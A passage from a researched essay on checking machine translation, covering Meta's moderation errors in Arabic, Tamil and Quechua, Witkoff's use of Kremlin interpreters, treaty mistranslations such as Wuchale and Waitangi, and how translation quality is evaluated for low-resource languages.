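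BSR suggested two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic. The software may have been less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. The software was also trained on reviewers' past decisions, so it probably repeated some of their mistakes. In another case, a contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa after taking a term from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Many people were using the hashtag to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

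BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users more than others, but found no intentional bias. It had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't say what the removal rates should have been.

In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) says it began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect in November 2024. It expects this to reduce errors but gives no figures. Meta also says it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, but in the same document it counts a recommendation as complete even if it has only partly implemented what it promised.

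### Tamil, Quechua, Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic

Elswah and colleagues compared moderation in four low-resource languages. They interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. In the survey, 58% of the Tamil respondents said platforms had removed or restricted their posts, as did 42% of the Quechua respondents, 41% of the Maghrebi Arabic ones and 22% of the Kiswahili ones. These reports don't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

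Apart from Tamil, the clearest evidence of moderation by translation concerns Quechua, a group of languages spoken in the Andes. A company representative said software sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Former moderators said some abusive posts stayed up because they used terms with no Spanish equivalent. Some users chose Quechua for posts they expected platforms to remove in Spanish.

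A Tamil journalist complained that platforms left up messages saying "I'm going to kill you" in Tamil but removed the journalist's own screenshots of abuse. A bad translation could explain why the threats stayed up, but so could a careless reviewer or software that couldn't handle Tamil.

Companies relied more on human moderators for Arabic and Kiswahili, but the moderators often came from a different country than the posts. A Tunisian might review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans reviewed most Kiswahili posts, including those from Tanzania. Tech Policy Press' *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* describes a similar finding from a study of posts about the war in Tigray, where superficial knowledge of a language was not enough to moderate it well. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to posts from their own country. Its users were happier with this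 approach, but the platform has only three million users.

Developers can also overestimate how well a multilingual model works. Elswah and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Nicholas and Bhatia, also for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that much of the non-English text collected from the web for training was itself machine-translated or scanned, often with errors. Platforms also evaluate their moderation software with machine-translated tests. A model could do well on English sentences translated into formal Tamil but fail on real posts, which may mix Tamil and English or spell Tamil in Latin letters.

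### Meta's case for wider coverage

Meta (2026) says that its newer AI systems can moderate languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. These models can judge a post without first translating it, but an employee who checks their decisions still needs to know the language or read a translation.

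The best argument for machine translation in moderation is that posts in many languages would otherwise go unmoderated. If no moderator reads a language, a death threat in it may stay up even after someone reports it. With a rough translation, a moderator could remove it within minutes. This argument is strongest for plain threats and common scams, and weaker for irony, new slang and local slurs. Moderating more languages also exposes more people to wrongful removals, including Quechua speakers who previously discussed politics in Quechua to avoid moderation.

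In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it will use AI as the main moderator only after the AI has consistently outperformed the company's existing systems in tests. That standard is demanding in English but low in a language where the existing system is a bad translation or nothing at all.

AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta wanted to raise this to more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The News International in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

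Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average but worse in some languages.

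Meta's global error rate has the same limitation. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in a quarter. But most posts are harmless and stay up, so this figure is a poor measure of how often a removal is wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts all removals for breaking its rules at less than 1% of content. If the true figures were close to 0.1% and 1%, about one removal in ten would be a mistake.

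The global error rate can also be low even when error rates in small languages are very high. If one post in 1,000 were in Quechua and Meta wrongly removed a fifth of those, this would add only 0.02 percentage points to the global rate. EU law requires the largest platforms to report their number of moderators and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language, but not for Arabic, Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua.

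### Appeals and missing evidence

People are well placed to correct mistranslations of their own posts, but they first need to know about them. BSR recommended that Meta explain how a post broke the rules, not just which rule it broke. Meta says it already gives specific reasons in the vast majority of cases, and it has shelved work on the rest. A removal notice could also include the translation the moderator read. The person who wrote the post about die-hard fans, or a friend who knew English, could then see what had gone wrong.

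Users may not be able to rely on the translated rules either. Internews' *Wait, Who’s Timothy McVeigh?* (2023) found that Facebook's Arabic rules on incitement mistranslated "call", a key term in the policy.

BSR found that users who didn't appeal wrongful removals kept the strikes on their accounts, which could make their other posts harder to find. Meta says that people make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that users can often appeal only to another AI model, which may repeat the first one's mistake. The Oversight Board, the independent body that can overrule Meta, received nearly 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided 53 cases, according to Lien and Vishwanath.

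Other speakers of the language can report threats that the company missed. About two-thirds of the people Elswah and colleagues surveyed had reported a post. In the Maghreb, civil society groups also pass complaints directly to contacts at the companies. But many countries have no such groups, and companies have laid off some of the staff who handled these complaints. Groups of users can also try to silence someone by reporting their posts en masse.

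Outside researchers can collect visible posts and ask Tamil speakers to look for threats, but they usually can't see what a company has removed. This makes missed threats much easier for them to document than wrongful removals. The company may not keep the removed posts. BSR recommended that Meta find ways to store removed material that people might later need to seek redress.

Meta has the opposite problem. It can review a sample of its removals, but the threats it missed are scattered among all the posts it left up. BSR reported that Meta had no specific measure of how much it missed. Meta does estimate how common some kinds of harmful content are. Violent and graphic content made up about 0.15% of Facebook views in late 2025, so a random sample of 10,000 views would include about 15 views of it. To get a reliable estimate for Tamil, Meta would need a large sample of Tamil posts and people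 who could read them. If reviewers used machine translations, they could miss the same threats again. Meta says it now uses AI to help make these estimates, so a threat that its moderation software can't recognise may be missing from its statistics too.

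## Why each side in diplomacy brings its own interpreter

A government can put its own bilingual person in the room, a safeguard that most users of machine translation lack. When two leaders meet, each usually brings an interpreter. *Protocol interpretation*, a page from Interpreters.travel, a company that sells interpreting, explains that each interpreter usually translates their own leader's words into the other side's language. The company reasons that this person knows the subject in detail and won't distort their leader's views. The other interpreter listens and can step in if something goes wrong.

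Suppose a French minister tells her British counterpart "Nous demandons un délai", which means "We are asking for more time". Her interpreter, tired after four hours of talks, says "We demand a delay." The British minister speaks no French and would take offence, but his own interpreter heard the original and can tell him that the request was polite.

Even experienced interpreters make such mistakes. KCUR's *The Pressures Of Being An Interpreter At A High-Stakes Summit* (2019) describes how an error by a veteran Soviet interpreter interrupted arms control talks between George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990.

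### What the second interpreter adds

An interpreter who works for one side can also report what the other side's negotiators say among themselves. In *Dear Negotiation Coach*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, an interpreter recalls working for a businessman in talks with people from the interpreter's country of origin. The other side spoke freely in front of the interpreter, who translated everything in a flat tone. The businessman understood what they intended and broke off the talks.

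Loyalty can also lead an interpreter to mistranslate. Crawford (2012), in *FCO language skills in action with added BBD*, recalls a tense meeting with the Bosnian president Alija Izetbegović in 1996, where an interpreter deliberately left something out to protect her boss from his own impatience. A neutral interpreter might do the same to keep a meeting calm. An interpreter for the other side has more reason to point out the omission, particularly if the missing words were a threat or a concession.

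But two interpreters can both misunderstand a technical term, or both decide that a small omission isn't worth interrupting a president for. Both may also want the talks to succeed, so their loyalties aren't entirely opposed.

At conferences of the four big powers in the mid-1950s, even a delegate who spoke only one language could roughly check the interpreting. An American heard a Russian speech in English while the speaker was talking. An interpreter then repeated the whole speech in, say, French, and another put that into English. If the two English versions conflicted, the American knew something had gone wrong. Each delegation also had language experts listening to the original.

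Interpreters also help to preserve a record. Harry Obst, a former head of the State Department's language office quoted by WSHU (2017), said that Richard Nixon sometimes met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev with only the Russian interpreter present, so no American record exists of what they said. ABC News, which also interviewed Obst, describes writing the official memorandum of the conversation as part of the interpreter's job. But in a court declaration published by Democracy Forward (2020), an American legal group, the head of the department's European interpreting branch reported never having drafted such a memorandum and knowing of no interpreter in the branch who had been asked to. Practice may have changed since Obst's time, or differed from meeting to meeting.

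Clinton Library's *Memcons and Telcons* explains that nobody records presidential meetings, so the memorandum is not a transcript, and a team of note takers attends to make it as accurate as possible. After Donald Trump took away his interpreter's notes at a 2017 meeting with Vladimir Putin in Hamburg, officials could still question the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, who had also taken notes. An American interpreter can also warn American officials about what was said, which a Russian interpreter would be very unlikely to do. According to a former official quoted by The Independent, Trump's interpreter at the 2018 Helsinki meeting alerted senior officials to worrying details immediately afterwards.

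### Witkoff's meetings with Putin

Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy in the talks on ending the war in Ukraine, does not speak Russian. In May 2025, NBC News, citing a US official and two Western officials, reported that he had broken with long-standing protocol by relying on Kremlin interpreters in meetings with Putin on 11 February, 13 March and 11 April. According to the American Translators Association's account of the report, two former American ambassadors said that Witkoff risked missing nuances and could not independently verify what the interpreters told him. The interpreters would also have translated his words into Russian for Putin, and he couldn't check that either.

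One of the Western officials pointed out that Witkoff would not understand anything Putin and the interpreters said to each other in Russian. Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Moscow who speaks Russian, called the arrangement "a very bad idea". He had heard Kremlin and American interpreters at the same meetings, and said their wording was never the same. After each meeting, he went over it with the American interpreter to get the written record right, which he said was impossible with a Russian official.

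According to *Witkoff uses Kremlin translators in meetings with Putin, NBC reports* (Fenbert, 2025), the White House replied that Witkoff "abides by all security protocols in coordination with the State Department". That statement neither confirms nor denies that he used Kremlin interpreters. NBC's sources did not identify any mistranslations, but without an American present who understood Russian, the US government would have found it hard to discover one.

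Witkoff may not have known whom one interpreter worked for. *Trump's interpreter was sent to talks at the Kremlin* (2026), by the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo, describes Kremlin footage of another meeting that spring, in which Witkoff asks a woman whether she is the translator and whether she is from the embassy. She seems to answer yes to both. Agentstvo identifies her as Natalya Koshkina of the Russian Foreign Ministry. She might have meant something else by "yes", but Witkoff could easily have concluded that the US embassy had sent her.

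An American interpreter, Tatiana Albert, travelled to Moscow with Witkoff after the scandal, according to Agentstvo. In January 2026, the interpreter who had worked for Trump at the Alaska summit joined Witkoff at the Kremlin, where Putin's usual interpreter was also present. By September, officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Treasury were attending too, according to Axios' *Witkoff and Kushner meet with Putin about ending Ukraine war* (2026).

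### What did Putin offer in August 2025?

Witkoff met Putin again on 6 August 2025. According to a source in *The 'land swap' that wasn't*, a Reuters investigation (Slattery, Landay and Rinke, 2025), Witkoff indicated to European leaders the next day that Putin would withdraw from the Ukrainian regions of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson if Ukraine gave up Donetsk and Luhansk. A day later, the source said, Witkoff told European security advisers that Putin was not offering to withdraw.

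Journalists have published conflicting explanations:

- The German newspaper Bild reported that Putin had demanded a "peaceful withdrawal" of Ukrainian troops from the two regions, and Witkoff thought he was offering to withdraw Russian ones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Trump's envoy Witkoff may have misunderstood Putin's demands regarding ceasefire in Ukraine* (2025) relays this from anonymous sources.
- A source told the Washington Post that Putin had offered to stop fighting there, which the Americans took to mean that he would pull out. Meduza's *U.S. incorrectly believed Putin was willing to return occupied parts of Kherson* (2025) summarises this version.
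- Salama and Lemire, in *Did the White House Not Understand What Putin Was Really Offering?*, cite five officials briefed on the conversation. They said Putin had offered to drop Russia's legal claim to the regions but did not mention the soldiers stationed there, and Witkoff never asked.

Reuters could not determine what the two men had said. The White House did not address the specific episodes, and the State Department denied that its officials were at odds.

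None of these explanations requires an interpreter to have made a mistake. If Putin spoke of a "peaceful withdrawal" without saying whose, an accurate translation would have been equally unclear. Under the third account, the translation could have been perfect. Witkoff may also have had an American interpreter by then. There is therefore no proof that using Kremlin interpreters in the spring led to what happened in August.

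Better notes would probably have helped in any of these cases. One source told Reuters that Witkoff had no State Department note taker with him and so had no record of Putin's precise proposals. An experienced note taker might also have prompted him to ask which army would leave.

### How governments compare treaties

Negotiators can correct a treaty more carefully than a conversation because they have time to read it. Treaties between the United States and Russia typically end with a statement that the English and Russian texts are equally authentic, meaning that neither is legally just a translation. A State Department language official told The Moscow Times (2011) that one or two American linguists compare the two texts line by line before signature. If the English reads "may inspect" and the Russian "must inspect", they can have the mismatch corrected before the treaty binds anyone.

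Even careful drafters can't always find equivalent terms. Hansen-Lohrey's *Reconciling Divergent Meanings in the Interpretation of Multilingual Treaties* gives the example of "public order", which means different things in English, French and Arabic.

Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers differences in meaning between a treaty's language versions. Each authentic text has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails. Readers may presume that a term has the same meaning in every text. If a comparison shows a difference, lawyers first try the ordinary methods of interpretation, such as looking at the context and the negotiating history. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

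Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that these rules give only "a mere veneer of certainty". Three disputes about a treaty between Turkey and Turkmenistan support that criticism. The English and Russian texts seemed to differ on whether investors must go to local courts before seeking arbitration. None of the arbitrators spoke Russian, and the three tribunals reached three different conclusions. The presumption that the texts agree also gives a monolingual lawyer little reason to look for a difference.

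### Wuchale and Waitangi

Ethiopia and Italy signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Amharic and Italian on 2 May 1889. Article 17 of the Amharic text allowed Emperor Menelik II to use Italy's help in dealing with other powers. The Italian text required him to, and Italy used it to claim Ethiopia as a protectorate. Menelik's court had few people who could compare the two texts. He learned of the difference after signing, when European governments told him to communicate with them through Italy.

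Menelik rejected the Italian reading and later renounced the treaty. Italy invaded in 1895 and lost the Battle of Adwa on 1 March 1896, where thousands died on each side. That October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence and the two countries cancelled the treaty. Italy wanted to expand in the region anyway, so a better translation might not have prevented a war. But an Ethiopian adviser fluent in Italian could have told Menelik before he signed that the Italian version required something the Amharic version only allowed.

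The translators of New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi were fluent, but they both came from the British side. In February 1840 the British representative, William Hobson, gave his English draft to the missionary Henry Williams, who translated it into Māori with his 21-year-old son Edward. More than 500 chiefs signed the treaty, and nearly all of them signed the Māori text.

| | English text | Māori text |
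|---|---|---|
| What the chiefs gave the Crown | "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" | "te Kawanatanga katoa", all the governorship |
| What the Crown guaranteed them | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands and other property | "tino rangatiratanga", the highest chieftainship |

A chief could reasonably have thought he was accepting a British governor but keeping his own authority. People still dispute whether Williams chose milder words to win signatures or couldn't find better ones. Missionaries had already used "kāwanatanga" in the Bible, and it appeared in an 1835 declaration of independence. If Hobson had asked Williams to translate the word back, Williams would presumably have answered "sovereignty". A Māori adviser with good English and no duty to Hobson would have been a much better check.

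New Zealanders are still arguing about the result. Parliament set up a tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims under the treaty, and in April 2025 it voted 112 to 11 against a bill to define the treaty's principles.

### Replacing interpreters with machines

A second interpreter is useful only if they make different mistakes from the first and are willing to point out the ones they notice. Suppose that each of two interpreters would misunderstand a share p of sentences in the same way, and that each corrects any error they recognise. The share that neither corrects is:

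p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both always fail on the same sentences. If p is 2%, about 4 errors in 10,000 sentences survive when ρ is 0, 102 when it is 0.5, and 200 when it is 1, because the second interpreter then catches none of the first one's errors.

Two translation programs trained on much of the same text can make the same errors. If both delegations used the same model, even on separate devices, they would have almost no independent check on the translation. Two human interpreters may have studied the same textbook, but they have usually learned their languages in different countries, and each has an employer who would be angry to discover that the interpreter had left out a threat.

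Unlike a delegation's own interpreter, a translation program has no employer to be loyal to. A delegation could imitate part of that loyalty by instructing a chatbot to flag any translation that might harm the delegation's interests, but this wouldn't help if the model had learned the wrong meaning of a word. A program supplied by the other government could be no more trustworthy than that government's interpreter. Confidentiality is also harder to protect, because an ordinary translation app may send every sentence to a company's servers, whereas State Department interpreters typically hold top secret clearance, according to Middlebury's *The Ethics of Interpretation*.

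Machine translation already affects what people read about diplomacy. Agentstvo labels its English article on the Kremlin interpreters as machine-translated. McFaul told NBC in English that he "debriefed" his interpreters, but an English page of the Russian magazine The New Times, apparently translated by machine from Russian, describes him as interrogating them. A reader could conclude that he distrusted his own staff. NHK's subtitles about the Senkaku Islands caused more trouble.

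A translation program could still help an envoy who would otherwise have only the other side's interpreter. If Witkoff had used a secure one in early 2025, he could have compared its English with the Kremlin interpreter's, much as the American delegates compared two English versions in the 1950s. It might also have translated Russian remarks that nobody interpreted for him. Its mistakes would probably have differed from a Kremlin interpreter's, and it would not have been designed to hide anything for Putin.

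## Languages with poor machine translation and few people to check it

A foreign ministry can hire a second Russian interpreter much more easily than it can find someone to check a translation into Northern Sámi, which some 20,000 people speak in the far north of Europe. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a quality-estimation tool they built for a contest that included Northern Sámi. They didn't speak the language and had no rated translations to test the tool on, so they made a test set from 2,000 passages. They assumed that half were correct and damaged the rest by deleting words, inserting random ones, changing punctuation and pasting in bits of the source text. A tool that spots such damage could still miss a wrong dose in a well-formed sentence. Garland and Berger admit that their test set was "nowhere near equivalent" to a real one.

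### Why the two shortages coincide

Translation software learns from parallel text (texts paired with their translations), which somebody, often a government, a court or a publisher, has to pay translators to produce. Those translators can later correct machine drafts, write reference translations for tests and rate new systems. If nobody has ever paid for much translation into a language, it will have little parallel text and few professional translators.

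Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present a Meta system that covers about 1,600 languages in *Omnilingual MT*. They found that translation quality rose with the number of paired texts, with clear changes at about 40,000 and 1 million. They call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million pairs, and extremely low-resource if it has only 1,000 to 40,000. The Bible supplies about 30,000 pairs, and for many languages that is most of the paired text that exists. A model trained mainly on the Bible has little or no training text on subjects such as antibiotics. Meta's broadest test also used the Bible, so a good score on it is weak evidence that the system can translate a hospital leaflet well.

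A language can have many speakers but little data. The organisers of the 2025 translation contest treated Bhojpuri as one of their two lowest-resource languages, although it has about 50 million speakers in northern India and Nepal. Bhojpuri speakers do much of their formal writing in Hindi. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, but Iceland runs its schools, courts and parliament in the language, and the organisers could recruit paid Icelandic translators with 3 to 25 years of experience.

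A language may have many speakers but few who can translate English into it. Alastruey and colleagues describe a common pattern in which older people speak the local language and the country's official one, while their grandchildren in the city speak the official language and English. For languages such as K'iche', in Guatemala, Meta therefore allowed translators to work from Spanish. That helps a developer build a test set, but an English-speaking nurse with a leaflet in K'iche' would need two people to check it, one who knows K'iche' and Spanish and another who knows Spanish and English.

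### Checking tools need human ratings too

Developers typically train a quality-estimation program f by making an average error like this one as small as possible:

(1/N) ∑ (f(x_i, y_i) − h_i)²

Here N is the number of rated examples, x_i and y_i are the source and target texts of example i, f(x_i, y_i) is the program's score and h_i is the human one. If none of the examples is in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo, the sum does not penalise the program for misjudging Ewe translations. The program may still judge them reasonably well by analogy with other languages, but only Ewe speakers can check whether it does.

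Quality scores for these languages can be hard to interpret. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) found that quality-estimation tools rated machine-made training data in African languages about as highly as human translations. But metrics that compared the output with reference translations suggested that quality still lagged behind European and Asian languages. The data may be worse than they look, or one set of scores may be wrong. The tools also had not been trained on some of the languages.

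Simpler metrics can also err by giving low scores to acceptable translations. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that two native speakers rated 50 Google translations into Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal, and found them acceptable. Scores from METEOR, a metric that matches words with those in a reference translation, had a correlation of only 0.12 with the speakers' ratings of meaning. One reason is that Wolof speakers borrow French words, so a translation with "tournoi" for "tournament" loses points if the reference uses a different word.

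*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) tested another metric, BERTScore, which measures how similar texts are by converting them into numbers. It gave texts in the same language a similarity above 0.99, so it could hardly distinguish good translations from bad ones. For Hausa, Claude scored highest on every automatic metric, but human raters preferred GPT-4o.

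Developers can also check translations by having software translate them back, but they may have only one program that supports the language. *AFRICAPTION* (2025) used Meta's NLLB model to translate image captions into Hausa, Igbo and Ewe, then checked them by having NLLB translate them back. It also collected 102 ratings from native speakers for Yoruba, 38 for Igbo, 37 for Hausa and two for Ewe. Even if both Ewe ratings had been favourable, the true share of bad Ewe captions could have been as high as 78%.

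Many developers now ask a large language model to score translations. Cohere did this for *North Small Translate* (2026) because older metrics no longer agreed well with human judgments. A language model has usually been trained on more text in a small language than any metric trained on ratings has, but developers still need human ratings to check how well it scores, and they often don't collect any. *Pearmut* (2026) examined 108 translation papers from three major conferences in 2025. Of the 81 that called for human evaluation, 55 had none.

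### Results from the 2025 contest

The human scores that Kocmi and colleagues report for the 2025 contest vary enormously between languages. These are for translations from English, out of 100:

| Target language | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 83.2 | 1.7 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 53.0 | 70.3 |
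| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Different people rated each language, so scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable. But within a row, the best system scored higher than the human translator in Bhojpuri and scored well below the human translator in Icelandic, even though Icelandic has professional translators. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi, and a model can apply much of what it learned from Hindi. Alastruey and colleagues suggest the same explanation for languages that systems translate well with fewer than 1,000 paired texts.

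Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, has no close relative with a large supply of text. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable. That is probably right, but the human translation scored just as badly, so either the translator did poor work or the raters were unreliable. The raters' agreement with one another was the lowest in the contest, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although raters of Chinese reached only 0.23. The Maasai raters also marked fewer errors per passage than the Bhojpuri raters but gave far lower scores, perhaps because they marked whole passages as single errors. The organisers would need more people who read both English and Maasai to settle whether the translation or the ratings were at fault.

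The automatic ranking couldn't help. The organisers didn't trust their main metrics in Maasai or Bhojpuri, so they used only chrF++, which counts the letter sequences and words that a translation shares with a human reference. In Maasai, systems therefore scored higher for resembling a reference that the raters had given 9.6.

Speakers of Hausa and Fongbe rated translations by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini out of 5. Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers, scored between 4.0 and 4.5, while Fongbe, a language of Benin, scored between 1.0 and 2.2. A hospital that had tested a system in Hausa would have learned almost nothing about its quality in Fongbe, just as the good Spanish results in Seattle did not predict the results in Somali.

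### Fluent text in the wrong language

Systems that were supposed to translate into Maasai often produced Swahili. Many Maasai people speak Swahili, but it belongs to a different language family, and a patient who reads only Maasai couldn't use it. An English-speaking nurse would see unfamiliar words in Latin letters in either language. If she had the software translate the Swahili back into English, she would probably get her own sentence, because the Swahili might be an excellent translation.

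The same problem probably explains the strangest scores in the table. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, which is used in news and official documents, instead of the Arabic that Egyptians speak. Kocmi and colleagues note that quality-estimation programs usually don't receive the requested language as an input. In the formula above, f depends only on x and y, so a good translation into the wrong language can get a high score. Tencent had also used automatic scores to train the system, which would tend to raise its automatic rank even where people disliked its translations.

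Readers can often understand a translation that scores low for using the wrong variety of their language. Most Egyptians who can read would understand a warning in standard Arabic, and might find it more natural than Egyptian Arabic on an official notice. Dari and Iranian Persian are also largely mutually intelligible, which makes the exceptions easy to miss. If a program offers only "Persian", a reviewer from Tehran might approve every sentence it produces for an Afghan reader. In an asylum claim, the Dari word "mama", meaning uncle, could be translated as "midwife", its meaning in Iranian Persian.

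Language labels can be wrong or too broad before anyone uses the translation program. Alastruey and colleagues describe text in Arabic dialects that was labelled only as Arabic, so the model couldn't learn to tell the dialects apart. Software that identifies languages makes similar mistakes. In the 2025 contest, it often mistook Serbian in Latin letters for Croatian or Bosnian, though it correctly flagged some supposedly Marathi translations that were partly or mostly in Hindi.

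Translations into spoken varieties without a standard spelling are hard to score, even when the software chooses the right variety. Egyptians write "I want" as both "ʿāyiz" and "ʿāwiz" (transliterated from Arabic). A metric that counts matching letters will give a lower score to whichever form the reference translator didn't use. Bilingual raters can ignore such differences, but they have to agree on which ones to ignore. Serbian uses two alphabets, and some raters in the contest penalised translations just for being in the wrong one, with scores ranging from 10 to 90.

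### Unread translations become training text

Companies train new models on web pages, including uncorrected machine translations, so the next system may learn the errors in a published translation as normal usage. This is a bigger problem in a small language, where a few bad pages may be a large part of everything online, than in English, which has billions of good pages.

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found signs of this in web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020, well before ChatGPT. They matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most data appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Much of the text translated into many languages came from low-quality articles, such as tips for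 new boat owners, and few publishers would hire eight translators for such articles. Translations of sentences found in eight or more languages also scored about six points lower on quality estimation than those of sentences found in only two.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that, in lower-resource languages, machines produced most of the translated text and a large fraction of all web text. The first conclusion is better supported than the second, because they couldn't calculate the translated share of all text for the 36 languages with the least data. They also measured translation quality only between large languages such as English, German and Chinese, where human ratings were available to train the quality-estimation program.

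Small editions of Wikipedia have the same problem. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and deleted almost everything in it, according to *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article. People who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it. Wikipedia later closed the edition. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained some machine-translated text.

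These figures show that machine translations have entered the training data, but not how much worse they have made the software. Developers can remove many of them, for example by discarding sentences that appear in a large number of languages. Developers also add machine translations deliberately, as Meta did with about 135 million sentences. They usually have software translate human-written text from the small language into a large one, then train the model to turn the flawed translation back into the original. The model therefore doesn't learn to imitate the software's errors. The danger comes mainly from machine translations that developers mistake for human writing.

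### Which languages have improved

Some of the clearest evidence of progress comes from the 2025 contest, in which the same raters scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and NLLB, which Meta released in 2022. Gemini scored 94.9 to NLLB's 75.6 in Bhojpuri, 94.2 to 53.5 in Serbian, and 77.6 to 24.1 in Icelandic. NLLB was built to translate single sentences and the contest used longer passages, which probably widened the gaps. Even so, Icelandic translation improved from mostly bad to fairly good in three years.

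Newer models cover many more languages. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares the company's latest translation models with the previous generation. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest model in each generation, from Tencent's own scoring method and an independent one called GEMBA. Both methods use language models to compare the output with a reference translation.

| Languages | Tencent's scorer, old → new | GEMBA, old → new |
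|---|---|---|
| 64 lower-resource languages, to and from English | 67.8 → 92.7 | 67.4 → 87.2 |
| The same 64, to and from Chinese | 63.9 → 91.5 | 66.4 → 86.6 |
| Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese, to and from Mandarin | 79.5 → 83.9 | 69.6 → 70.2 |

The gains in the first two rows are large by either measure, though the old model did not support those 64 languages. Microsoft's translation service averaged 79.4 on Tencent's scale for pairs with English, so users of other products have gained less. In the last row, the improvement is modest on one scorer and almost zero on the other. The two scorers differ by about 14 points in their ratings of the new model in those five languages, compared with about 3 points for Chinese paired with better-resourced languages. Tencent compared the two language models behind its scorer with human raters only in Chinese and English, so it is hard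 to say which scorer is more accurate for Tibetan.

Translation out of small languages has improved more than translation into them. Alastruey and colleagues report that Meta's system translates sufficiently well from more than 400 languages, about twice as many as before. It gives at least somewhat useful translations from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200. Translation into small languages is thus weaker, and English speakers who can't read the output won't notice even when it is garbled.

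The 2026 WMT translation contest added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Tencent left all three out of its results. The contest's reference translations, where they exist, are also less independent than before, because they are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected (WMT, 2026). A machine-made reference in Northern Sámi could contain the same mistakes as the translations it is meant to test.

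### Tests that speakers build

Speakers can improve both the translations and the tools that check them. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 human ratings of news translations in 13 African language pairs, about 4,800 per pair, and trained new metrics on them. The metrics clearly outperformed an earlier one for African languages and were competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, particularly in languages such as Twi, Luo and Yoruba. A company could afford to collect as many ratings per pair for many more languages if it could find the raters.

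For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), two health professionals rated human and machine translations of 100 medical documents into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Both scored well, but the human translations were significantly better for medical accuracy and fluency. The professionals also agreed more often about the human translations. Few small languages have such a test, and its results give a doctor treating a Tetun-speaking patient better evidence than any average over 64 languages.

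The main obstacles to checking translations in these languages are a lack of money and a lack of people. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025) limited its human evaluation to translation into five African languages because of the cost, and most of its reviewers had also translated the material in the test set. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) plans to test translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related varieties spoken in Namibia and Angola. It will ask 5 to 10 native speakers of each, drawn from about 40 volunteers who already support the project, to rate 50 sentences. These speakers may score the project's translations generously, but they will notice if a sentence meant to be in Oshindonga comes out in Oshikwanyama.

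## Rules that require a qualified person to review machine translation

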